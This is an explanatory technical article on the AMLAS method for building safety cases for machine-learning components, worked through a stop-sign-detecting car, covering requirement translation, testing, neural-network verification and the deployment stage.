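# How AMLAS and related safety-case methods argue from a verified machine-learning model to a safe system

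## Safety cases and the place of a machine-learning component in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations in industries such as nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control call for safety cases. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learning component. One such component is the neural network that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Engineers can measure how often the network goes wrong on a set of test images, but most of the difficulty lies in arguing from that measurement to the safety of the car.

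Ordinary software starts from a detailed specification, and engineers can check the code against it. Machine learning replaces the specification with a collection of examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the established methods of software assurance do not carry over to a product made this way. It adds that where an industry has no settled practice, developers must be able to explain to others why they think the product is safe. A safety case is that explanation, and it holds only in the context it was written for. A case for a car on British roads does not cover the same car in Germany, where some of the signs are different.

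### How to read a safety argument

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. The standard comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents such an argument as a diagram. Researchers at York developed it in the early 1990s with industrial partners such as Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, who wanted to present their safety reasoning at several levels of detail.

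Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car can stop in time once it has detected a stop sign. A very small GSN argument might have these four elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (GSN's word is "goal") | Rectangle | The car can stop within 80 metres anywhere in its operating area. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue from the worst case: top speed on a wet road. |
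| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The car never exceeds 40 miles per hour on roads with stop signs. |
| Evidence (GSN's word is "solution") | Circle | Report of wet-road braking tests from 40 miles per hour. |

The reader starts at the top. The strategy describes how the top claim is split into narrower ones, and the splitting continues until a claim is narrow enough for a document to support it directly. A full diagram would have at least one more rectangle between the strategy and the test report, with a claim such as "the car stops within 80 metres from 40 miles per hour on wet asphalt".

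Adelard, a London safety consultancy that makes software for drawing these diagrams, describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support within the argument. Here the assumption is that the car keeps to 40 miles per hour, and nothing in the table shows that it does. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car that needs 55 metres to brake from 40 miles per hour needs about 86 from 50. If a software update later raises the car's speed limit to 50, the claim at the top will be false even though the test report is still accurate.

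GSN also has a symbol for context, which fixes the terms and conditions under which a claim holds. For a self-driving car, the most important context is usually the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions the makers intend the car to operate in, such as road types, weather and light. The phrase "anywhere in its operating area" has no definite meaning until somebody writes the ODD down. Writing a complete ODD is hard for open roads, and Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how to show that an ODD is complete.

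Much of a safety argument recurs from one project to the next, so engineers keep reusable arguments, called argument patterns, with blanks in curly brackets that they fill in for a particular system. For example, the top claim of AMLAS reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment", and the team building the car would replace the bracketed text with "The object detection component". A pattern may contain undeveloped claims, which others must support. GSN also has a special mark for these claims, so readers who know the mark can find them easily.

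Patterns save work and spread good practice, but a borrowed argument can be dangerous in a system it does not fit. An older complaint concerns GSN itself. In his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave objected that a diagram's top claim can drive the whole exercise towards a conclusion that was already assumed, in this case that the aircraft was acceptably safe. He also disliked the charts, some of them yards long, that consultants produced as an end in themselves. A diagram makes the steps of an argument visible, but someone still has to challenge them.

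### The stop-sign car

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. ECSS, the European body for space standards, similarly defines it as an existing or potential condition of an item that can result in a mishap. York's worked example is a car that must obey stop signs, and the hazard is the car entering a junction without stopping. This is a hazard even when the junction is empty and nobody gets hurt.

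In the layout that Paterson and colleagues describe, a video camera films the road. Image processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame, since a single high-definition frame holds more than six million numbers. The object detector then draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". An object database combines these results with data from other sensors and tracks where objects are and where they are heading. Because its capacity is finite, it has to merge some objects and discard others. The decision component uses the database to choose an action, which the brakes, accelerator and steering carry out.

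In this car, the *model* is the trained network that turns a frame into labelled boxes. The *component* is that network running on its actual hardware and software, and the *system* is the whole car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines the component this way. A test result for the model may not hold for the component, because engineers often have to compress a network to fit the computer in a vehicle, and compression can reduce accuracy. Drawing conclusions about the system from the component is harder still, because everything downstream of the detector can lessen or worsen the effects of its errors.

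A detector error causes a hazard when, for example, the detector misses a stop sign in fog in every frame up to the junction. The database never receives the sign, so the decision component does not brake and the car enters the junction at speed.

A detector might instead miss the same sign in only one frame. A car at 40 miles per hour takes about four and a half seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 130 pictures in that time. A sensibly designed decision component would still have about 129 detections and would brake as usual.

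On a test set of separate images, every missed stop sign counts equally. A detector that misses signs in 5% of frames might miss each sign in about six of 130 frames, at scattered moments, which hardly matters. Or it might detect nineteen of every twenty signs in every frame and never detect the twentieth. The miss rate is about 5% in both cases, so that rate alone is not enough to determine whether the car is safe.

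A detector can also endanger the car even when it recognises a sign correctly, if it gets the sign's position wrong. Paterson and colleagues describe a motorway junction where a sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway. If the detector misplaces that sign, the car may stop abruptly on the main carriageway, with traffic behind it.

### What AMLAS covers

AMLAS begins after somebody else has done the hazard analysis. Safety engineers working on the whole car identify the hazards, judge how much risk is acceptable and write system safety requirements, such as a requirement that the car obey traffic signs. AMLAS takes those requirements as an input and proceeds in six stages:

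1. In *safety assurance scoping*, engineers describe the component, the system and the environment, and allocate to the component its share of the system safety requirements.
2. In *requirements assurance*, they translate that share into something measurable on the model, such as a limit on missed detections.
3. In *data management*, they specify, collect and check the data for training and testing, and keep one data set away from the developers for later verification.
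4. In *model learning*, the developers train candidate models, record their decisions in a log and select one candidate.
5. In *model verification*, the team tests the selected model, independently of its development, on data that played no part in making it, and sometimes adds mathematical proofs about its behaviour.
6. In *model deployment*, engineers install the model on its hardware, connect it to the rest of the system and argue that it still meets the safety requirements.

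At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, and the completed patterns together make up the safety case for the component. The team can also return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the model performs poorly in heavy rain, the team may collect more rainy images, retrain the model, or reconsider the requirement.

Hawkins and colleagues limit the scope of AMLAS to the component and warn against using it without other standards for safety-critical systems. The top claim of the AMLAS argument depends on an assumption, labelled A1.1, that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. Under the usual rules of GSN, the AMLAS argument does not support this assumption. According to the 2021 guidance, the support has to come from the safety case for the overall system. A team could therefore carry out all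 six stages correctly for a detector whose requirement was wrong from the start.

This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone does the other half. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, also recommends considering the entire system that contains the AI before focusing hazard analysis on the AI component.

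AMLAS is also limited in the kind of learning it covers, as it focuses mainly on offline supervised learning. "Supervised" means that people supply the right answer with each training example, here the correct box and label for every sign in an image. If *f* is the unknown function that gives the right answer for any image, training looks for a function *h* that approximates *f* on the examples and, ideally, on other images. "Offline" means that learning ends before the car goes on the road. If a model kept learning in service, its makers would have to show that every change it might undergo is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

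Generative models also fall outside the main scope. According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, the work primarily concerns traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models and their relatives. Other researchers have started to work beyond these limits. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with cars driven by vision-language-action models, networks that take in images and text and produce driving actions. It lists AMLAS among recent assurance methods, but this does not show that AMLAS is sufficient for such a car.

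### Where the method came from and who uses it

The six stages of AMLAS developed over about two years. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed methods for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough, and sorted them into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. For each stage, it listed the properties that the stage's products should have. Training data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. These four stages became the last four of AMLAS.

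In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues added a requirements stage before the four existing stages and supplied argument patterns. They also showed where the model fits in a larger argument, whose top claim is that the component's contribution to the safety of the system is acceptably managed. The claim about the model sits below this, alongside three others about integrating the component into the system, monitoring it in operation and managing its updates. Picardi and colleagues developed the claim about the model in detail, but left the other three as single boxes and identified deployment as an area for further research.

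The February 2021 guidance added a pattern for deployment and the scoping stage, which brought the number of stages to six. The 2025 paper in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* presents the whole method again, with a revised deployment stage and the stop-sign car as its example.

The broadest statements about the current use of AMLAS come from York itself. In *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy calls AMLAS the world's first methodology of its kind and says that industries across the globe have used it since its launch in 2022. That date probably refers to the interactive web version, which the university announced in *New assuring autonomy guidance website launched* (2022); the document itself is a year older. The Centre quotes one company, Craft Prospect, which applied AMLAS to a simulated satellite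 mission for spotting wildfires and reports using it in further work on autonomous space technology.

The Centre also cites three published safety cases: the wildfire system, an emergency brake for pedestrians and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Members of the AMLAS team co-wrote the wildfire and sepsis papers. The pedestrian-braking case is independent, so it is probably the most informative about how the method works when others use it. Paterson and colleagues add a system for prostate cancer diagnosis that is in clinical use and undergoing trials, also with AMLAS authors involved. They also report that AMLAS has supported guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the English National Health Service, and work on an international standard for AI in road vehicles.

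Their assessment is more modest than the one on the Centre's web page. They write that the published studies give some evidence that the method can be applied, chiefly to supervised learning. They say they are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case and how that case fits within the case for a whole system.

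## From a system hazard to a verified model

Three of the six AMLAS stages carry the argument from the stop-sign hazard down to test results for a neural network: Stage 1 (scoping), Stage 2 (requirements) and Stage 5 (verification). York's documents spread this argument over several diagrams. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

1. The system safety engineers derived the right requirements and gave the component the right share of them.
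2. That share gives due credit to other parts of the car, and to people, that could catch the component's errors.
3. The ML safety requirement, which the team can measure on the model, preserves the meaning of the allocated requirement.
4. The model meets the ML safety requirement on verification data that its developers never saw.
5. The test platform, and any mathematical model used in a proof, represent what will run in the car.

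Stages 3 and 4, on data and training, add reasons to trust the model, but they cannot stand in for any of the five.

### Where the stop-sign requirements come from

Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs the car may miss. They suggest taking a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark and setting a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car meets in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The engineers then work out how many detections the decision component needs, and how far away the car must detect the sign to stop without harsh braking, even at top speed on a bad road. Three requirements on the object detector result:

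- **SR1:** it must detect "any stop sign" on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the chance that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** it must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The paper contains no calculation of these numbers from the permitted misses. As a hypothetical example, if the car may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and passes 200 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 20,000. SR1 contains no comparable figure.

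An engineer could read SR1 as requiring the detector to find each sign in 95% of that sign's frames. That would be very safe. A car that needs 55 of the 80 metres to brake from 40 miles per hour has about 1.4 seconds, or some 40 frames, to detect the sign, and a detector that missed it in six of those frames would still find it in 34. But no finite test can show that every sign on the road meets this requirement. Another engineer could pool the frames from all signs and require the detector to find the sign in 95% of them. A detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame would then pass, although it misses a thousand times as many signs as the supposed limit allows.

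SR2 also depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate of just under 1% allows almost 18 phantom stop signs a minute. That rate is tolerable only if the decision component ignores detections that last for a single frame.

AMLAS does not check reasoning of this kind, which can contain ordinary mistakes. Although the team itself allocates the requirements in Stage 1, their correctness is only an unsupported assumption (A1.1) in the argument.

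In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, for example, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require a car to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when it is 50 metres away. They conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop, assuming a speed of 60 kilometres per hour and comfortable braking on a damp road that slows it by 20 kilometres per hour every second.

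At that rate, however, the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 kilometres per hour, so it covers only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't brake. The discrepancy is harmless here because it makes the requirement stricter and leaves the car a second and a half to react. An error of the same size in the other direction would have been dangerous, and a team starting from A1.1 would have inherited it.

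Work on the model can reveal some errors in the system-level analysis. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to analyse what can go wrong with the model's outputs and to report any new failure modes to the engineers who assess the whole system. This only helps if those engineers are willing to reopen their analysis.

### Credit for maps, other sensors and people

A detector with a backup does not need to be as accurate as one that works alone. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise engineers to consider redundancy when allocating requirements, and to set less demanding requirements for the learned component where conventional components share its task. They give similar advice about people who oversee the component or take over when it fails.

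The right amount of credit depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose the car also carries a map of stop signs, the camera misses 5% of signs, and the map lacks 2%. If the two failures are unrelated, the car misses 5% of 2%, or one sign in 1,000. But the signs missing from a map are often new or temporary, and a temporary sign at roadworks may also be dirty or half hidden behind a van. In the worst case, the camera misses every sign that the map lacks, and the car misses one sign in 50, twenty times as many.

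Human oversight raises the same difficulty. Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In their cancer-screening example, the requirements on the model depend on how closely an independent clinician scrutinises its output. A clinician who sees the model's output first is probably a weaker safeguard than one who reads the scan without it, and so deserves less credit in the safety argument.

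The AMLAS argument pattern has no separate claim about such credit. It includes the system description as context, but the credit is only implicit in the allocated requirement. A reader of the finished safety case sees "95% of frames" but cannot tell from the diagram whether that figure relies on a map or a watchful driver. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues describe a car with several parallel channels of information, but they cautiously give no credit for a map or a second sensor when deriving SR1.

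### From metres to bounding boxes

Even a correct requirement on the component may be impossible to test directly on the model. A neural network receives pixels and returns boxes, so someone has to translate a requirement about junctions or braking distances into one about pixels and boxes. The translation can lose part of the meaning.

In the 2021 guidance's pedestrian-crossing example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues turn this into a requirement that every bounding box be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

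The new version drops much of the original, including the 50 metres. A detector that misses a pedestrian completely does not violate the new version, because it has drawn no box. Hawkins and colleagues add requirements that partly address these omissions. The model must find people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, place them within five pixels of their actual position, and cope with the expected range of lighting and with people in any pose. They give these figures as examples and do not derive them.

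The 10% limit comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, who applied it instead to the boxes that people draw when they label the training and test images. An oversized label would mark free road as occupied, and a label that cut off an arm would make the measured position less accurate. Gauerhof and colleagues also require the detector itself to miss an object in no more than one frame in five and to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. The first requirement relies on a later component that ignores single-frame changes, and the second on a judgement that 50 centimetres leaves enough margin.

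A box that is 10% too large meets the 50-centimetre requirement sideways, since a person half a metre wide gets a box at most five centimetres too wide. Along the road, the error could be much larger. If the car judged distance only from a person's apparent height, a box 10% too tall would make someone 50 metres away seem about four and a half metres nearer. The car in this example has a stereo camera, which can measure distance by comparing two views. The same box may therefore be accurate enough for this car but not accurate enough for one that relies on apparent height.

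Gauerhof and colleagues also tried their requirements on a detector they trained on a public set of driving videos. Its log-average miss rate, a standard measure that averages misses over a range of false-alarm rates, was about 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For unobstructed pedestrians, it was about 47% at heights of 50 to 75 pixels and about 7% at 200 to 400 pixels. Distant people look smaller, so the detector performed worst at the distances that matter most for the requirement.

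The researchers could not test the one-in-five limit because they had no software to track a person from frame to frame. Most pedestrians in the videos were also less than 50 metres from the car. Without written requirements, nobody would have had a reason to reject this data set, which is a point in favour of the York approach.

### One number for three requirements

For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues replace SR1, SR2 and SR3 with a single measure called mean average precision. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. The detector gives each box a confidence score. If the car accepts boxes with lower scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the average of the precision *p*(*r*) over all levels of recall *r*:

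AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

"Mean" refers to averaging over object classes, so for stop signs alone the measure is AP. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5.

The first ML safety requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, extends MLR1 to difficult conditions: four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

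MLR1 does not guarantee SR1. Suppose each image in a test set contains one stop sign, and a detector finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest and never raises a false alarm. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. The detector passes MLR1, but it detects the sign in only 90% of frames, and SR1 requires 95%.

Meeting the common overlap threshold doesn't show that the position requirement is met either. A box 10% too large in both width and height has an overlap of 1/1.21, or about 0.83, with the true box, so it counts as correct. If the car estimated distance from the size of the box, it would place a sign 80 metres away about seven metres too near, whereas SR3 allows an error of 1.2 metres.

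Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.90 threshold needs justification. They propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that any overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. But safety needs the reverse, that any position error violating SR3 also violates MLR1. Otherwise a model can satisfy MLR1 and still put signs in the wrong place, as with the oversized box.

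The choice of a single number is odd, because the same paper warns that one value is rarely enough to define safe performance. The 2021 guidance also warns that over-reliance on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. A better translation would have kept SR1 and SR2 as ML safety requirements and counted misses sign by sign, which would have preserved more of the meaning. SR1 and SR2 are already rates per frame, which a team can measure directly on test images, and Paterson and colleagues do compare candidate models on those two requirements in Stage 4.

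AMLAS requires a team to justify the translation and to validate the result, either by expert review or by simulation. For a simulation, the team builds a virtual car whose detector obeys the ML safety requirements and runs it through a set of operational scenarios. This is a sensible check, but its outcome depends on which pattern of errors the team chooses to simulate, because detectors with the same average precision of 0.90 can make different errors.

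Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) raised a more general objection to York's work in *The missing link*. They found that the 2020 argument patterns gave no details of how to refine system requirements into component requirements. They called the pedestrian example compelling, but wrote that it offers "no general approach" for connecting the two levels. Their template, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, calculates the connection.

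They were criticising forerunners of AMLAS, but the objection also applies to AMLAS, which requires a team to make and defend the translation without specifying a method. The York researchers would reply that no complete method exists for open roads. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component and what its explicit requirements state, and they consider a complete set of concrete requirements very hard to formalise. Four years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

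### Testing on unseen data

Once the team has its ML safety requirements, it fills in the Stage 5 pattern for each one. The team can support the top claim with testing, formal verification (mathematical proof about the model), or both, and must justify its choice.

| Part of the argument | Claims |
|---|---|
| Whole argument | G5.1: the model satisfies the ML safety requirement. G5.2: verification was independent of development. |
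| Testing | G5.3: the model satisfies the requirement on the test data. G5.5: the test results show this. G5.6: the test platform represents the operational platform. G5.9: the test data are sufficient to check the intent of the requirement. |
| Formal verification | G5.4: certain formally stated properties hold. G5.7: the proofs succeed. G5.8: the formal model represents the real model and its environment. |

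Independence matters because developers who can see the verification images may unintentionally tune the model to them. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of independence to match the criticality of the model. For a critical model, this may mean a separate team or even a separate organisation.

Claim G5.9 is harder to support. Paterson and colleagues want testers to choose verification data with an adversarial mindset, so the data will over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Where real photographs are lacking, the testers alter existing ones. This is a good way to find faults, but the resulting score doesn't directly measure how well the model will perform in operation, where such cases are less common.

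Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog, and fog makes up 2% of driving. It finds 98.6% of signs on the road but 89.5% on a test set that is half fog. The same detector would pass or fail a 95% threshold depending on the mix of images, so a requirement such as MLR1 has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the mix.

A detector can also perform well on average but poorly under a particular combination of conditions. The features in MLR2 have 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, a tester needs 59 different, randomly chosen signs without a miss. Testing all 1,728 combinations this way would take about 102,000 signs. Paterson and colleagues concede that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems, so they use proof as additional evidence.

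### What a proof about a neural network covers

Tests check individual inputs, whereas a proof covers a whole region of them. If *f* is the network, *X* a set of inputs and *ψ* a property of the output, a verification tool tries to prove that *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*. Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. Here *X* might contain every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a given photograph by at most *ε*, and *ψ* requires the network to give all these images the same label.

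Most tools calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes their sum and another their difference, so both results lie between −2 and 2. A third neuron adds the two results. The second input cancels out, so the total is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only ranges gives wider limits of −4 and 4.

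If safety required the total to stay below 3, the crude method would return "unknown" even though the property holds. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, or split the inputs into smaller regions and examine each one. With enough splitting, the tool reaches a definite answer, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

The technique is most convincing when the inputs have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has neural-network versions with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs that represent turn advisories. Engineers can specify which advisory the network must give in a given situation and use a tool to prove that it does. Translating safety requirements into provable properties is much harder with images, and AMLAS requires the team to justify the translation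 separately (J5.2 in the pattern). Hawkins and colleagues remark that knowing a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in the pixel values of one image tells a user little about its performance in rain.

Paterson and colleagues try to close this gap for fog with a tool called DeepCert. They place a mathematical model of fog, with strength *ε*, in front of the network instead of letting every pixel vary freely. The tool then proves, for each image in the verification set, that no fog weaker than a certain *ε* causes a misclassification. A plot in the paper shows mean average precision falling as the fog thickens, with MLR1 failing once *ε* exceeds 0.5. This threshold is illustrative and does not come from measurements on a real detector.

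A measured threshold would still need interpretation. Paterson and colleagues argue that the model is robust enough if 0.5 exceeds the fog expected in normal operation, but someone must convert 0.5 into visibility in metres to make that comparison. Real fog also hides a sign at 80 metres much more than one at 20, so a formula that whitened the whole image evenly would misrepresent it. The proof applies only to foggy versions of the images in the verification set, so it doesn't cover other signs.

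The 2025 paper adds that formal verification does not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. That remains broadly true of object detectors in late 2026, although the number of parameters is no longer the best way to express it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list a benchmark with a 138-million-parameter image classifier, in which some tasks change a single pixel and others change the whole image. The tasks closest to the stop-sign car are much smaller:

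- The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one box still finds the same object after a small change to the image. It does not require the box to be in the right place.
- The traffic-sign networks classify images at most 64 pixels wide, and most of their weights can take only two values.
- The vision transformers, a more modern design, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

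Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on some wide networks. They also completed a proof for a network that classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels. This helps, but the worst case is still exponential. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural-network verification as an open problem. They repeat that wording from the year before, so the benchmarks are better evidence of the field's current state.

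A larger proof would still cover only the network. Sasaki (2026) distinguishes the open-loop properties in this competition, which relate a network's inputs to its outputs, from the closed-loop behaviour of a system that contains the network. Whether the car stops at the line depends on closed-loop behaviour, because each of its actions changes the camera's next image.

### Whether the tests represent the car

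Claims G5.6 and G5.8 connect the verification evidence to the model that runs in the product. A team may test its model on a powerful data-centre computer and then install it on a small one in the car. A proof may describe an idealised network that differs slightly from the one that runs. Hawkins and colleagues include both claims in the 2021 pattern but state that the guidance does not develop them further. Paterson and colleagues keep both claims in the 2025 pattern but add no method for supporting them in Stage 5.

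Proofs are difficult partly because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Rounding errors depend on the software version, the processor and even the order in which the computer adds numbers. These differences can change the label the model assigns to an input near the boundary between two labels.

Ladner and colleagues met this problem when judging whether a tool had found a genuine counterexample, an input that violates the property. They fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and put results that were correct only to within 0.0001 in a separate category. This makes the competition repeatable, but they acknowledge it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. Some tools do allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers say the calculations of their tool, which came third in 2026, remain valid under floating-point arithmetic,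 the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

Verification tools can also contain bugs. The 2025 competition included a benchmark in which every property was false, so any tool that reported a proof was probably faulty. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore needs evidence that the tool is reliable, such as agreement between two tools that different teams wrote.

Rounding changes the network much less than compression does, which often stores the weights with far fewer digits. The compressed network then computes a different function from the one in the proof, so the team must either verify the compressed version or show that the difference is too small to matter. Repeating the tests on the car's own hardware would remove much of the doubt about the test platform, and AMLAS leaves that to Stage 6.

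## The AMLAS deployment stage in its 2021 and 2025 versions

Stage 6 of AMLAS starts with a verified network and ends with a claim about that network when deployed in a product. York has published two versions of the stage. In the 2021 guidance, the team installs the detector in the car and tests whether the car behaves safely. In the 2025 paper, the team mainly checks that the detector works as well on the car's computer as it did during verification, and leaves testing the whole car to others. The top claim is almost identical in both versions, so the change is easy to miss.

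### The 2021 version: testing the whole car

Hawkins and colleagues begin with the model, the system safety requirements, descriptions of the system and its environment, and a set of operational scenarios, each describing a sequence of events that could occur in use. For example, the stop-sign car might approach a junction at 40 miles per hour on a wet road while a parked van hides the stop sign until the car is 60 metres away.

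The team first integrates the model by installing the network on its processor and connecting the input to the camera and the output to the object database. It may do this in several steps, from processor to subsystem to car. If the processor is too weak, the team may have to train a less demanding model. The team also writes down the assumptions behind its evidence, for example that the car drives only in daylight, and arranges for the car to check them during operation.

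Much of this activity concerns errors. Hawkins and colleagues assume that a learned model will sometimes be wrong, and they require the rest of the system to stay acceptably safe when that happens. The team therefore keeps an *erroneous behaviour log*. Before deployment, the log lists the wrong outputs that the team expects, based on earlier test results, and the wrong inputs that might reach the model because of sensor noise, complex surroundings or an attack. Once the system is running, the log also records the errors that monitoring detects.

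The log might record that the detector loses a sign for two or three frames when a lamp post passes in front of it, and that it never finds a sign whose upper half is behind a branch. The decision component can bridge a gap of three frames by remembering the sign, but it can't remember a sign that the detector never found. For the second error, the car needs another safeguard, such as a map, or its makers have to accept the risk. The engineers who design the rest of the car can make that choice only if they know about both errors, which they would look up in the log.

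Next, the team tests the integration. It runs the system through the operational scenarios, in simulation or on real hardware, and compares the results with the system safety requirements. Then it fills in the deployment pattern, which has nine claims:

- **G6.1:** With the component deployed, the system satisfies the allocated safety requirements.
  - **G6.2:** The integrated system satisfies them in all the defined scenarios.
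    - **G6.4:** The integration test results show this.
    - **G6.5:** Any simulations represent the operational system well enough.
  - **G6.3:** The system goes on satisfying them throughout its operation.
    - **G6.6:** The design of the surrounding system ensures this.
      - **G6.8:** The design provides enough monitoring of wrong inputs, wrong outputs and broken assumptions.
      - **G6.9:** The system responds acceptably to whatever the monitoring detects.
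    - **G6.7:** The component's actual behaviour in operation satisfies the requirements.

G6.2 covers only the scenarios on the team's list. If no scenario includes a parked van, G6.2 can be true of a car that drives past every sign hidden by one. The pattern therefore includes a written rationale (J6.1) that the list is good enough. A second rationale (J6.2) justifies the list of errors that G6.8 and G6.9 rely on.

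Claim G6.7 concerns how the car behaves in operation, which nobody can observe before the car is in use, so at approval a team could support the claim only with trials. Hawkins and colleagues write that a complete safety case would need argument and evidence here, and they refer readers to York's online body of knowledge for more.

The tests also don't fully match the claims. They check the car against the *system* safety requirements, such as obeying stop signs, whereas G6.2 is about the requirements *allocated* to the component, such as detecting signs in 95% of frames. A car could stop correctly in every scenario even if its detector found signs in only 80% of frames, because that is still 32 detections in 40 frames. To use a scenario test as evidence for G6.2, a team has to record the detector's output as well as whether the car stopped.

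This mismatch is useful because it lets the 2021 tests provide evidence against assumption A1.1, that the allocated requirements are right. If the detector meets its 95% requirement and the car still fails to stop in some scenario, then either another part of the car is at fault or the allocation was wrong.

The pattern is less polished than the one in Stage 5. It labels the integration test results as context (C6.2), although the team needs them as evidence. Hawkins and colleagues also introduce the final activity with a paragraph that names the Stage 5 verification pattern and its inputs, presumably a copying error, so a team that followed it literally would fill in the wrong diagram.

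### The 2025 version: testing the platform

Paterson and colleagues begin by setting aside the work that comes with deploying any safety-related component, whether or not it uses machine learning. System-level testing and safety assessment belong to that work, and they place both "outside of the scope of the AMLAS process". The remaining stage has four activities:

1. *Capture the deployment assumptions.* The team records the hardware, sensors and software libraries that the model depends on. It also records what inputs it expects the model to meet, and how the car will detect that it has left those conditions.
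2. *Validate the platform.* The team compares the actual hardware and software with the log and shows that any difference is harmless. For a newer version of a library, this could be evidence that the new version behaves like the old one.
3. *Test the integration.* The team writes a plan with the tests, the expected outcomes and the reasons why these tests are enough, then runs them.
4. *Complete the argument.*

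In the stop-sign example, the car's computer is the one in the assumptions log, but the software is different. The developers trained the network with the TensorFlow library, and the small computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite. Converting the network to TensorFlow Lite compresses it by *quantising* its weights. With eight bits, a common choice, each weight can take only 256 values.

The team therefore repeats its verification on the car's hardware to show that the detector still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. Suppose the original network found signs in 97% of frames. If the converted one finds them in 95.5%, it still meets the 95% that SR1 requires. If it finds them in 94%, the team has to retrain it or convert it less aggressively.

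This repeat supports claim G5.6, about the test platform, which lacked that support in Stage 5. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues told teams to check their assumptions about the hardware during integration, but the deployment pattern contained no claim about the result of that check.

The 2025 pattern has six claims:

- **G6.1:** With the component deployed, the system satisfies the allocated safety requirements.
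  - **G6.2:** Differences from the assumed hardware or software do not compromise this.
  - **G6.3:** Integration testing demonstrates that the deployment is sufficient.
    - **G6.5:** The testing is enough to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold after deployment.
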